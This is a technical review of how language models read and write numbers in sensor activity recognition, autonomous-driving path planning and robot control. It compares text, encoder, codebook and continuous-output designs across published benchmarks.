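Statistics such as the mean discard the order of the readings. The series 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 have the same mean, standard deviation and range, but the first could come from a regular shaking movement and the second from a single change of posture. The frequency measures help to distinguish them, but they don't show when a brief event happened. The model still has to read the statistics as written numbers, so this method shortens the prompt but doesn't avoid the tokeniser.

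**Plots** preserve the order and overall shape of a signal, and a longer recording does not need a larger image. But a plot limits how precisely a model can read a value. If a plot 500 pixels high covers accelerations from −20 to 20 metres per second squared, each pixel represents 0.08 metres per second squared, and smaller differences largely disappear. The model also has to read the numbers on the axis to find the size of a reading. Parker and colleagues prefer an encoder to plots partly because plots lose precision.

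**Trained encoders** replace the written numbers with vectors, as in the forecasting systems that use patches. In STELLA, a system for recognising activities on phones and watches, an encoder turns a whole window, whatever its length and number of channels, into 16 vectors, which the language model reads along with a written instruction. One version of the medical model in *OpenTSLM* (2025) instead keeps the signal separate from the text, and the language model draws on it through additional connections, a method called cross-attention.

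An encoder can lose magnitude more completely than text does. Many encoders first rescale a signal by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

rescaled reading = (reading − mean) / standard deviation

This makes two very different heart-rate recordings identical:

| Heart rates | Mean | Standard deviation | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 62, 58, 60 | 60 | 1.41 | 0, 1.41, −1.41, 0 |
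| 180, 186, 174, 180 | 180 | 4.24 | 0, 1.41, −1.41, 0 |

TsLLM therefore encodes the mean and standard deviation separately, on a logarithmic scale, and adds the result to the vectors that represent the signal's shape. Without this step, the language model could not tell a resting heart rate from a fast one, which it could easily do from the written numbers.

Performance depends heavily on the quality of the encoder. When Rastogi and colleagues replaced the encoder in their system with another general-purpose one, the average F1 score fell from 81% to 61%. A model can also misdescribe a signal that it receives as vectors. In one of their examples, someone was opening a drawer, but OpenTSLM described "regular, repeated footfalls" and answered "walking".

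### Text, statistics and vectors on the same datasets

*STELLA* (Sivaroopan, Zomaya and Thilakarathna, 2026) lists results for several of these approaches on the same public datasets. The table shows F1 scores for two of the datasets. USC-HAD has six channels from a single motion sensor, and MHEALTH has 21.

| System | What the language model receives | USC-HAD | MHEALTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARGPT | Raw readings as text | 21.0% | 22.1% |
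| LLM as VA | A summary of two numbers | 32.1% | 30.1% |
| RAG-HAR | Summary statistics and similar labelled examples | 58.6% | 96.7% |
| SensorLLM | Vectors from an encoder | 61.2% | 89.4% |
| STELLA | Vectors from an encoder | 72.0% | 97.2% |
| Best listed system without a language model | – | 62.8% | 96.5% |

Raw text did worst on both datasets, but this is not a controlled comparison. Sivaroopan and colleagues took the earlier results from published papers, which used different language models. HARGPT was not trained on the task, whereas SensorLLM and STELLA were. SensorLLM's developers used a ready-made encoder and fine-tuned the language-model side of the system, while STELLA's encoder was trained on labelled recordings.

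RAG-HAR is the most informative example of giving a language model sensor data as written numbers. It describes each channel with statistics, finds similar recordings with known activities, and gives both to the model. It scores almost as high as STELLA on MHEALTH, so a system can recognise activities very well without converting the signal into vectors for the language model.

But most of the accuracy may come from the similar recordings. In a separate test of STELLA on one MHEALTH participant, a simple vote among the three most similar recordings scored 90.7% without using the language model's judgement. A language model in RAG-HAR could likewise get many answers right by copying the most common label, even if it interpreted the statistics poorly. Testing it with the labels but without the statistics would show how much it uses the numbers.

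The STELLA team also ran a better-controlled experiment, but it compared only encoders. They connected seven encoders to the same unchanged GPT-2 model, gave each one 16 vectors and trained them in the same way. STELLA's encoder did best on all three datasets tested. On USC-HAD, it scored 81.0% and the others scored between 69.0% and 75.9%. These scores are not comparable with those in the table because this experiment divided the data differently. The result shows that the design of the encoder matters, but the experiment did not test written numbers under the same conditions.

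### Separating the causes of failure

Papers often blame tokenisation for poor results that could have at least four causes, each of which suggests a different remedy.

| Possible cause | Remedy that should help |
|---|---|
| The model misreads magnitude | Padding numbers or splitting them differently |
| The recording is too long | Shorter windows, statistics or an encoder |
| The model has seen too little sensor data | Training on labelled recordings |
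| Units or calibration are missing | Stating the units and adjusting for the device and wearer |

**Too little training** is the cause with the strongest evidence. Zhang, Ayush and colleagues trained versions of SensorLM with the same type of encoder and the same minute-by-minute data, but with different kinds of captions. Some captions gave statistics, some described trends and spikes, and some named the activity. The table shows the results on the 20 activities, where 0.5 is again chance.

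| Captions used in training | Without further training | With a simple classifier trained on the encoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Trends and spikes | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Activities | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Activities, trends and spikes | 0.84 | 0.94 |

Without captions that named activities, SensorLM scored as close to chance as Gemini and Gemma had, even though no text tokeniser had split its sensor readings. The last column shows that its vectors still contained useful information about the activities. A model may therefore score near chance because it hasn't learned which signals go with which activities, rather than because it has misread the numbers. The comparison with general language models is imperfect because they have already learned a lot about swimming and skiing from text, but they may never have learned what either looks like in accelerometer data. Parker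 and colleagues found little high-quality time-series data in the text used to train language models.

**Excessive length.** Sivaroopan and colleagues varied the length of the recordings but kept the number of vectors given to the language model fixed, which separates the effect of losing information from the difficulty of reading a long prompt. On USC-HAD, shortening the window from ten seconds to one reduced the F1 score from 83.4% to 77.3%. On MHEALTH, going from four seconds to one reduced it from 96.2% to 94.2%, and six seconds did slightly worse than four. Truncation therefore lowers scores, but on these datasets the drop is far too small to explain scores near 20%. Testing the effect of long prompts would require varying the number of tokens while keeping the information the same.

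**Missing units and calibration.** An accelerometer lying still measures gravity, which is 9.81 in metres per second squared and 1 in units of *g*, and turning the device upside down changes the sign. A model can read 9.81 correctly and still misinterpret it if it does not know the unit or how the wearer carried the device. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* that recordings also differ in calibration, sampling rate and the position of the sensor on the body.

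In the 2023 study of health data, adding context to the prompt, such as "Classify the given Interbeat Interval sequence in ms", improved results on almost all tasks. The phrase includes the task, the signal and the unit, so the study does not show how much the unit contributed. The general models in the SensorLM experiment were given units but still performed near chance.

Differences between people can also cause errors in a system that never reads numbers written as text. For the USC-HAD participant on whom STELLA did worst, Sivaroopan and colleagues adapted the encoder to that person's labelled recordings and let the system look up similar recordings from the same person. The F1 score rose from 70.8% to 92.7%. The average benefit is probably smaller, because they chose the hardest participant.

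**Misread magnitude.** None of these experiments isolates this cause, but two of them suggest that exact values matter less for such tasks than one might expect. Parker and colleagues compared encoders that preserved the signal with different accuracy. One reproduced the rescaled readings with a squared error of 0.005, and the model using it answered 54.0% of questions about electrocardiograms correctly. Another had a squared error of 0.217, so its values were typically off by almost half a standard deviation, yet the model using it answered 55.9% correctly. The difference is small, but the more precise encoder had no advantage. Other changes that reduced precision did lower the score, so a system cannot discard detail indiscriminately.

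Similarly, when Sivaroopan and colleagues reduced the number of vectors for each MHEALTH window from 16 to four, the F1 score fell only from 96.2% to 95.3%. Those four vectors represented 4,200 readings, although each vector has hundreds of components. To recognise walking, a model apparently needs the rhythm and rough strength of the movement, not the last digit of each reading. Models represent approximate size reasonably well, so misreading size is probably not the main reason they fail at activity recognition.

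A direct test would give a model the same short recording several times and change only how the tokeniser splits the digits, as Singh and Strouse did with commas in addition problems. A version with extra separators in the wrong places would show whether any improvement came just from having more tokens. The experimenter could also ask for the largest reading along with the activity. If the model finds the largest reading but labels running as sleeping, it probably read the numbers well enough but failed to connect them to the activity.

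## Planning vehicle paths as written coordinates

A driving model that plans a path has to output many numbers at once, each part of a position the car should reach. Some planners built on vision-language models, which take images as well as text, write these positions as ordinary digits. Others compute the coordinates directly, or choose from a list of tokens that each stand for a small movement. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), also covers planners that score ready-made paths and pick the best.

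### From camera images to a written path

*OpenDriveVLA* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds a planner on Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. A vision network turns images from cameras around the car into vectors that represent the scene, the other road users and the map. The language model receives these vectors, the driver's command and a written description of how the car is moving. It then writes six *waypoints*, the positions the car should reach at half-second intervals over the next three seconds. Each waypoint has two coordinates, measured from the car's current position. A program converts the text back into numbers.

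*AutoVLA-D* (2026), which describes another planner, gives an example of such a path, where x is the distance forward in metres and y is the distance to the left.

| Time | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s | 2 s | 2.5 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | +3.97 | +8.00 | +12.23 | +16.65 | +21.53 | +26.11 |
| y | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

The car is driving almost straight ahead at nearly 9 metres per second. The model writes the waypoints in order, so each coordinate depends on the ones before it. Qwen2.5 gives every digit its own token, which avoids the misaligned chunks that caused errors in addition. It still has to handle numbers that gain a digit, as x does when it goes from 8.00 to 12.23.

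The table shows what four possible slips would cost in the last waypoint, (+26.11, −0.12).

| Slip | Written value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| First digit of x | +16.11 | 10 m |
| Last digit of x | +26.12 | 1 cm |
| First digit of y | −1.12 | 1 m |
| Sign of y | +0.12 | 24 cm |

Averaged over the six waypoints, the first slip adds about 1.7 metres to the path error and the second adds less than 2 millimetres. Cross-entropy loss does not distinguish between them because it does not take distance into account.

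A speed check like the one suggested earlier for single positions would catch the 10-metre error but miss the 1-metre error in y, because the smaller error hardly changes the distance between waypoints.

### How researchers score a path

In the simplest tests, called *open-loop*, the model plans from a recording of human driving, and a program measures how far each waypoint is from the car's recorded position at that moment. Many planners use nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 city driving scenes of 20 seconds each.

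Papers calculate the average distance in two ways, named after the planners ST-P3 and UniAD. Under the ST-P3 convention, the error "at three seconds" is the average over all the waypoints up to then. Under the UniAD convention, it is the error of only the three-second waypoint. For the largest version of OpenDriveVLA, this error is 0.55 metres under ST-P3 and 1.21 metres under UniAD. Averaging the results at one, two and three seconds gives 0.33 and 0.66 metres, so the choice of convention alone can double a planner's reported error.

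A low open-loop error does not prove that a planner takes the road into account. When Zhou, Han and colleagues removed the camera input from their smallest model, its average error (UniAD metric) rose only from 0.68 to 0.77 metres. Removing the description of the car's current state raised it to 1.34 metres. In most recordings the car's motion changes little, so a planner can do well by extending the car's current motion.

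*Closed-loop* tests expose this weakness. A simulator moves the car along the planned path and generates the next images from its new position, so errors accumulate. Suppose a planner steers 10 centimetres too far to the right every half-second. In an open-loop test, each plan starts again from the recorded position, so the half-second error stays at 10 centimetres. In a closed loop, the car is 2 metres off course after ten seconds unless the planner corrects the drift.

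Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test, has 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of situation, such as merging and emergency braking. It reports the share of routes completed without a serious violation, and a driving score that rewards progress and deducts points for infractions. *SpaceDrive* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists results showing that a planner can have a low open-loop error and still fail in closed-loop driving. AD-MLP, a small network that plans from the car's own motion without camera images, had an open-loop error of 0.35 metres (ST-P3), close to OpenDriveVLA's, but completed no Bench2Drive routes successfully. OpenDriveVLA has only open-loop results.

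### Text and continuous coordinates on the same model

The largest reported disadvantage of text comes from a planner called Max-V1. In *Less is More*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B to plan from a single front-camera image. One version wrote its waypoints as text. The other produced a placeholder for each waypoint and computed two continuous coordinates for it. The table shows their errors in metres under the UniAD convention.

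| Output | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.58 | 3.12 | 5.01 | 3.24 |
| Continuous | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

The program also could not parse 11.4% of the text outputs. Some had too few waypoints, some had waypoints with the wrong number of coordinates, and some contained characters that were not numbers.

These format failures are separate from misjudged distances. A path with nine waypoints instead of ten fails the format check even if all nine are accurate. An output that cannot be parsed has no measurable distance error, so the 3.24-metre error presumably covers only the 88.6% of outputs that could be parsed. The failures are inherent to text coordinates, as Yang, Zhan and colleagues call them, only if the model can choose any token at any time. A program can block every token that would break the format, such as a letter where a digit belongs, which would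 fix the parsing without making the distances more accurate.

The tokeniser is an unlikely cause of the distance errors, because this model also reads and writes single digits. The text version's error grows by about 1.6 metres every second, as it would if the model misjudged the car's speed by 1.6 metres per second. Neither version received the car's speed, and a single still image gives only indirect clues to it. Results from other planners on nuScenes, again under the UniAD convention, suggest that having the speed matters far more than the number format.

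| Planner | Output | Receives the car's recent motion | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-V1, text version | Text | No | 3.24 m |
| SpaceDrive | Continuous | No | 2.93 m |
| OpenDriveVLA, 3 billion parameters | Text | Yes | 0.67 m |
| SpaceDrive+ | Continuous | Yes | 0.62 m |
| AutoVLA-D, text-only version | Text | Yes | 0.60 m |
| Max-V1, continuous version | Continuous | No | 0.34 m |

These planners also differ in their cameras, training and base models, but all except one fall into two groups by whether they receive the car's motion. Within each group, text and continuous coordinates have similar errors. The exception is the continuous version of Max-V1, which did better than all the others without receiving the car's speed. Its error was higher, at 0.70 metres, on the validation recordings that the other planners used, but that is still surprisingly low for a planner given one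 still image. Yang, Zhan and colleagues ran each experiment only once. The tenfold gap is weak evidence about the effect of writing coordinates as digits until someone reproduces the result with the car's speed in the prompt.

The continuous version also tends to merge different possible paths into one, a weakness that the average distance does not show. Yang, Zhan and colleagues derive their squared-distance loss by modelling each waypoint as a bell curve of fixed width, which has only one peak, so a planner trained this way tends towards the average path. If drivers pass an obstacle equally often on the left and on the right, that average goes straight into the obstacle, whereas written digits can represent both options.

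### A text planner that failed in closed loop

Li and colleagues examined OmniDrive-L, an earlier planner that writes coordinates as digits. On nuScenes, its planned right turns followed a few similar paths, while the recorded turns varied much more. In Bench2Drive, it completed fewer than 10% of the routes. In one example, the planned paths were almost straight lines whose direction swung randomly from side to side, and the swings grew until the car left the road and hit a guardrail. When given information about the car's motion, the same design had an open-loop error of only 0.40 metres (ST-P3), which did little to reveal these problems.

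Li and colleagues' planner, SpaceDrive+, completed 55% of the routes. It estimates the distance to each part of the image and adds a vector for the part's three-dimensional position to its visual token. It uses the same kind of vector for coordinates in the prompt, and a small network computes the waypoints. The team concludes that coordinates written only as text are inadequate for reliable closed-loop driving.

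Their own experiments make that conclusion doubtful. They tested parts of the method separately, in open loop and without information about the car's motion.

| Position vectors used for | Average error (ST-P3) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.51 m | 4.53% |
| Coordinates in the text | 2.42 m | 5.06% |
| Parts of the image | 1.88 m | 2.45% |
| Both | 1.80 m | 1.88% |

Replacing only the written coordinates reduced the error by 9 centimetres and slightly increased collisions. Most of the improvement came from giving the model the positions of things in the image. Without information about the car's motion, SpaceDrive's own paths also partly collapsed, although it did not write digits. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced the problem. Li and colleagues did not repeat the closed-loop test with only the digits replaced, so the cause of OmniDrive-L's crashes is uncertain.

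Other text planners have done better in closed loop. *AutoVLA-D* includes tests in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that stages near-collisions. A version that wrote only text waypoints crashed in 49% of runs with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as its base model and in 68% with Qwen3-VL-4B. UniAD and VAD, two conventional planners without a language model, crashed in 89% and 93%. All of these rates are too high for road use, but planners that output text can still be competitive in closed loop.

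### Replacing digits with values

*DriveCode* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the digits in both the model's input and its output. Each physical quantity in the prompt becomes a placeholder, and a small network turns its value into a vector. When the model outputs a placeholder, a second small network computes a number from the hidden state. The first network then turns that number into the next input, so later numbers can depend on it. The loss for these numbers measures how far they are from the correct values.

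On nuScenes paths, DriveCode had an average waypoint error of 2.83 metres, about 8% lower than the 3.08 metres with text. The table shows results for predicting speed and turning angle from video of real driving. The text baseline used the same base model and training recipe as DriveCode.

| Measure | Text | DriveCode |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, root mean square error | 1.30 m/s | 1.08 m/s |
| Speed within 0.1 m/s | 30.1% | 27.5% |
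| Speed within 0.5 m/s | 60.9% | 64.6% |
| Turning angle, root mean square error | 8.98° | 7.71° |
| Turning angle within 0.1° | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| Turning angle within 5° | 95.3% | 93.7% |

The text model was almost exactly right more often than DriveCode, but its largest errors were bigger. Wrong leading digits would produce this pattern, though Wang and colleagues did not check for them. Root mean square error gives large misses extra weight, which favours DriveCode. For turning angles, nearly all of this error came from the 100 or so test clips, out of 2,100, with the sharpest turns. On these clips the error was 34° for DriveCode and 39° for text, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely.

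Another experiment on simulated driving tested the input and the output separately. The table compares each version's error with the error when both input and output were text.

| Version | Waypoints | Heading | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text input, numerical output | −16% | −11% | −4% |
| Numerical input, text output | +2% | +12% | +1% |
| Numerical input and output | −17% | −7% | −4% |

The gain came from changing how the model outputs numbers. Giving it exact values as input did not help when it still had to write digits, which suggests that reading the numbers in the prompt was not its main difficulty.

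On Bench2Drive, DriveCode had a driving score of 86.79, compared with 78.02 for SimLingo, a planner trained on the same data. SimLingo also computes its waypoints directly, so the gap is not evidence against writing coordinates as text. SimLingo's published score, as listed by Li and colleagues, is 85.07, so much of the gap may come from how it was retrained. Avoiding digits saved DriveCode little time, reducing its average answer time from 3.38 to 3.18 seconds.

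### Text and codebooks of movements

*AutoVLA-D* compares text with another alternative, a *codebook*, which is a fixed list of small movements, each with its own token. A program describes a path by replacing the movement in each half-second with the closest entries in the list.

The study built codebooks in three ways. Two, K-Means and K-Disks, pick typical movements from the training data, and each token represents a complete movement with forward, sideways and rotation components. The third divides each component into equal bins, so every half-second takes three tokens. This binning comes from robot control, although VLA-0, a robot model in the next section, writes plain numbers.

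Each planner used the same base model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and wrote its reasoning before the path. The benchmark, NAVSIM, simulates a four-second plan in which other road users do not react to the car. It scores the plan out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort, and the score can fall to zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the road.

| Output | 384 tokens | 768 tokens | 1,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
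| K-Means codebook | 85.3 | 85.8 | 86.7 |
| K-Disks codebook | 86.6 | 86.9 | 85.9 |
| Separate bins | 87.6 | 87.8 | 87.3 |
| Text (no codebook) | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.5 |

Text did better than all nine codebooks. It beat the best one by only 0.7 points, and each score comes from a single run, so the order of the top few could be due to chance.

One possible reason is precision. Each extra decimal place in text makes a position ten times as precise using the same ten digits, while a codebook needs more tokens to become more precise. If each token represents a complete movement, 768 tokens allow only about nine values for each of the three components, since 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. Splitting the tokens into separate bins for each component allows 256 values per component and almost 17 million combinations. But the bins cover only the middle 98% of the training data, so the most extreme movements are assigned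 to the outermost bins.

The study's measurements suggest that lost precision is not the main reason. Rounding a path to the 768 separate bins moved it by only 1.6 centimetres on average, and the other two codebooks of that size moved it by about 7 centimetres after four seconds. Doubling the number of bins halved the rounding error, but the driving score fell from 87.8 to 87.3. A more likely reason is that the model already knows digits from its original training but must learn the meaning of every new token from driving data. *AutoVLA-D* acknowledges that the model may not learn the rarest tokens well.

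In this test, a program normalised each coordinate by subtracting the training data's average position for that time step and dividing by the standard deviation. This keeps the numbers in a similar range at every step, so the model does not have to write 3.97 for one waypoint and 26.11 for another. On nuScenes, the planner wrote the coordinates in metres instead.

Codebooks were more useful for a first draft. The model's score rose from 88.5 to 90.8 when it wrote a path in separate bins before writing the final path as text. Writing the path as text twice raised the score only to 89.0, so the binned draft helped for some reason other than length, perhaps because its tokens describe movements such as slowing or turning more directly than coordinates do.

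### What changed besides the number format

Most of the comparisons that seem to show a weakness of text changed more than the way the model writes numbers.

| Comparison | What else changed | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Max-V1: text or continuous output | Output layer and loss | Continuous |
| OmniDrive-L or SpaceDrive+ | Image encoding, output layer and loss | Continuous |
| DriveCode: text or numerical output | Output layer and loss | Numerical |
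| DriveCode: text or numerical input, with text output | Only the network that encodes the input | Text, slightly |
| AutoVLA-D: text or codebook | Positions became step-by-step movements | Text |

Whenever text output did worse, the better system was also trained with a loss that measures distance. These results therefore cannot separate the effect of writing coordinates as digits from the effect of a training loss that treats a 10-metre error like a 1-centimetre error. Text did better in the two comparisons that kept cross-entropy for the output, but neither comparison included continuous output.

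Changing the training while keeping the text output would separate the effect of the training from the effect of the text. *AutoVLA-D* contains a partial test. Reinforcement learning, which rewards complete answers, raised the text-only planner's score from 88.5 to 89.7 without changing how it wrote numbers. A full test would train two copies of the same base model, one with text output and a distance-based loss, and the other with continuous output. Both would need the car's speed as input and would have to drive in closed loop.

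## Controlling robots and other machines with written numbers

A robot arm needs a new command several times a second. Each command typically has seven numbers: three for the position of the hand, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. An engineer can get these numbers from a general language model by describing the situation in a prompt, or can first fine-tune a model on *demonstrations*, which are recordings of the task done correctly. Prompted models fail at most manipulation tasks that are new to them, but a fine-tuned model that writes its commands as plain integers matches or beats most specialised designs on a standard benchmark.

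### Prompting with a grid

Zhang, Wu and Han (2026), in *Decompose and Recompose*, used a general 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 without any robot training. They kept the numbers short by dividing the workspace into 100 steps along each axis and angles into steps of 5 degrees:

position index = (position − lower limit) / step size, rounded down

angle index = (angle + 180°) / 5°, rounded down

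The table shows an example for a workspace that runs from −0.5 to 0.5 metres.

| | Original value | What the model writes | After converting back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.237 m | 73 | 0.235 m |
| Angle | 37° | 43 | 35° |

The grid removes minus signs, decimal points and numbers with more than two digits, but a position can be off by half a step, here 5 millimetres, and an angle by almost 5 degrees.

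The model writes only a few key poses per task, such as the one where the gripper closes, and a conventional motion planner computes the path between them. The prompt contains 20 solved examples from other tasks, in which every command has a label such as "Grasp" or "Release".

On AGNOSTOS, a simulated benchmark of 23 tasks that do not appear among the examples, this method succeeded in 26.4% of attempts, compared with 23.5% for X-ICM, an earlier prompting method. Two models with extensive robot training, π0 and OpenVLA, reached 17.5% and 13.6%. Even with 20 examples picked at random, the prompted model succeeded 21.6% of the time. Its success rate with the full method ranged from 0% on three tasks to 96% on one involving a USB device.

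On a physical arm, the average success rate over five tasks, such as stacking cups, was 36%. Zhang and colleagues report 25 trials per task, but success rates of 30% and 70% on some tasks would then mean 7.5 and 17.5 successes, so the average is only approximate. They did not repeat the tests with ordinary coordinates, so it is not known how much the grid itself helps.

### Giving the error instead of the position

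Suppose a robot strikes a puck towards a goal 0.800 metres away and the puck stops at 0.638. A prompt can include both positions or only the error, −0.162. Van der Merwe and Jha (2025) compared the two formats with GPT-4o in *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation*.

Three numbers give each stroke's angle, length and duration. After every attempt, the model receives these numbers and the error, and writes a correction to each number. The prompt includes 20 similar strokes, chosen from a collection of about 300, with the corrections that would have reached the goal. It does not explain what the numbers mean. All of them have three decimals, so their place values stay aligned in GPT-4o's three-digit tokens.

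The table shows the average distance from the goal, in metres, for the best of 20 attempts in four simulated tasks. In the rope tasks, the robot has to swing the tip of a rope through a point.

| Method | Puck, friction and size vary | Puck, goal varies | Rope, lengths vary | Rope, goal varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, error | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o, position and goal | 0.017 | 0.055 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
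| Linear model fitted to 20 examples | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| Random search | 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o, task described in English | 0.029 | 0.102 | 0.027 | 0.022 |

Giving the model the error helped most when the goal varied, reducing the distance by more than half in both tasks. This makes sense because when the goal is fixed, the error is the position minus a constant, so the model gains little from having the subtraction done for it. With a fixed goal, the error format was slightly better for the puck and worse for the rope.

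The last row shows that GPT-4o could do little when given an explanation of the task but no examples of corrections. In one prompt, the list of earlier attempts included a stroke that left the puck 65 centimetres short and one that left it 16 centimetres short, and the model repeated the worse stroke.

When a physical robot rolled a ball towards ten goals, the prompted model missed by 17 pixels on average and the linear model by 34. These tasks suit prompting because the model only has to adjust three numbers and gets 20 attempts.

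### Ways to encode a movement

*Vision-language-action models* take camera images and an instruction and output robot commands, but most do not write those commands as ordinary numbers. The table shows how different designs would encode a movement of 0.30 metres when the allowed range is −1 to 1 metre.

| Format | Example | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Bin number as text | RT-2 | "166", with 256 bins |
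| Reused vocabulary token | OpenVLA | A rare token that now stands for bin 166 |
| Compressed sequence | FAST | A few tokens for the whole movement |
| Continuous generator | π0 | 0.30, computed by an added network |
| Plain integer | VLA-0 | "650", with 1,000 steps |

RT-2 and OpenVLA both divide the range into bins, but OpenVLA gives up some of its vocabulary to name them.

FAST splits a series of commands into slow and fast waves. A smooth movement consists mostly of slow waves, so a few rounded coefficients describe it well. FAST then compresses these coefficients with byte pair encoding, the same method that splits written numbers irregularly in older language models.

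A continuous generator usually works by *flow matching*. During training, engineers mix a demonstration with random noise, and the network learns the direction from the noise to the demonstration. To produce commands, the generator starts from noise and moves in that direction in several steps. Different starting noise can lead to different commands, so the generator can represent two ways round an obstacle without averaging them. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, uses a simpler method that computes continuous commands directly. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) calls this method parallel continuous regression.

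### VLA-0: commands as plain integers

In *VLA-0*, Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues (2025) tested whether any of these additions are necessary. They used Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, without adding tokens, layers or an output network. A program converted each component of a command to an integer from 0 to 1,000. They prompted the model to write the next few commands as integers separated by spaces, and the program converted its answer back into commands.

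The researchers fine-tuned all the model's weights with ordinary cross-entropy loss, which took about 32 hours on eight A100 GPUs. They then tested it on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 40 tasks in four groups, running each task 50 times. The table shows average success rates for models with and without earlier training on large robot datasets.

| Model | Output | Without earlier robot training | With earlier robot training |
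|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-0 | Plain integers | 94.7% | – |
| π0.5-KI | Continuous generator | 93.3% | 94.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Direct continuous output | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| SmolVLA | Continuous generator | 88.8% | – |
| π0-FAST | Compressed tokens | 71.8% | 86.0% |
| π0 | Continuous generator | – | 94.2% |
| GR00T-N1 | Continuous generator | – | 93.9% |
| OpenVLA | Reused tokens | – | 76.5% |

VLA-0 had the highest score among the models without earlier robot training, and only OpenVLA-OFT scored higher among the models with such training. The gap between the two was widest on the group of long tasks, where OpenVLA-OFT scored 94.5% and VLA-0 scored 87.6%. These results show that written numbers can carry commands precise enough for a robot. They also suggest that cross-entropy can teach a model useful movements without a distance term, since VLA-0's loss has none.

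VLA-0's 94.7% on LIBERO is hard to compare with the prompted model's 26.4% on AGNOSTOS, because LIBERO tests tasks that the models saw in training and AGNOSTOS does not. π0 scored 94.2% on LIBERO and 17.5% on AGNOSTOS, so most of the difference between VLA-0 and the prompted model could come from the benchmarks.

Goyal and colleagues also tested VLA-0 on an SO-100, a physical robot arm, after training the model on 100 demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as picking up a banana. Its success rate was 12.5 percentage points higher than that of SmolVLA, which had already been trained on a large dataset from the same type of arm.

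### What the training recipe adds

One of two additions to ordinary fine-tuning that helped VLA-0 was averaging overlapping predictions. If the model predicts the next eight commands before each move, it has predicted each command eight times by the time the robot needs it. The robot executes the average of the eight. Suppose seven predictions are 650 and the eighth is 150 because its first digit is wrong. The average is 587.5, so the error shrinks from 500 steps to 62.5.

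The second addition hides random characters of the correct answer during training. Commands often change slowly, so a model can predict the next digit well from the earlier numbers alone. With some of those digits hidden, it has to rely more on the camera images.

| Version of VLA-0 | Success on LIBERO |
|---|---|
| Full recipe, 1,000 steps | 94.7% |
| Without averaging | 92.0% |
| Without hidden characters | 93.5% |
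| 250 steps | 93.2% |
| 4,000 steps | 94.2% |
| Separate camera images instead of one combined image | 94.5% |

With 2,000 attempts per version, chance alone can easily produce differences of up to about 1.5 points, so averaging is the only part with a clear effect. Without it, VLA-0 would be level with OpenVLA-OFT and slightly behind π0.5-KI in the group without earlier robot training. The researchers did not use averaging on the physical arm because it would have required running eight copies of the model at once.

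In *ICI-VLA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect from hiding characters during training. They fine-tuned a newer Qwen model to write commands in VLA-0's format, with three similar demonstrations in each prompt. Hiding characters raised the model's success rate from 71.5% to 97.7% on LIBERO, and from 10.7% to 60.4% on RoboTwin 2.0, a harder benchmark for two-armed robots. The researchers suspect that the model trained without hidden characters copied numbers instead of using information from the scene, though they did not examine its internal workings. Language models that forecast from written readings also seem to depend too much on the exact digits in the prompt.

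Yang and colleagues also compared VLA-0 with π0 on a two-armed physical robot. Across 1,000 trials each, VLA-0 succeeded 63.0% of the time and π0 66.4%, while ICI-VLA reached 83.2%. π0, the continuous generator, did slightly better than plain VLA-0 on all four tasks, but improving the examples and the training made far more difference than changing the output format.

### How many digits a command needs

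Dividing a robot hand's 2-metre range of movement into 1,000 steps makes each step 2 millimetres. Rounding to the nearest step then causes an error of at most 1 millimetre, and typically 0.58 millimetres (the step size divided by √12).

Whether this matters depends on how accurately the robot can locate objects. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The table shows the combined error for two hypothetical sensors, with typical noise of 2 millimetres and 0.1 millimetres.

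| Steps over 2 metres | Step size | Rounding error | Combined with 2 mm noise | Combined with 0.1 mm noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 mm | 5.8 mm | 6.1 mm | 5.8 mm |
| 250 | 8 mm | 2.3 mm | 3.1 mm | 2.3 mm |
| 1,000 | 2 mm | 0.58 mm | 2.08 mm | 0.59 mm |
| 10,000 | 0.2 mm | 0.06 mm | 2.00 mm | 0.12 mm |

With the noisier sensor, 1,000 steps are enough, because rounding increases the error by only 4%. With the more precise sensor, a fourth digit would reduce the error to a fifth of its size. Writing movements relative to the hand's current position also increases precision. If no single movement exceeds 5 centimetres in either direction, dividing that 10-centimetre range into 1,000 steps makes each step 0.1 millimetres.

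Extra digits also take time to write. On the physical arm, VLA-0 produced four commands a second, so each took 250 milliseconds. An object on a conveyor belt moving at 20 centimetres a second travels 5 centimetres in that time, 50 times the largest rounding error. If the model spends the whole 250 milliseconds writing and each number takes four tokens (three digits and a space), a fourth digit would add a quarter to the time, and the object would move another 12.5 millimetres. The extra digit would remove at most 0.9 millimetres of rounding error. A faster model therefore helps more with moving objects than a more precise format does.

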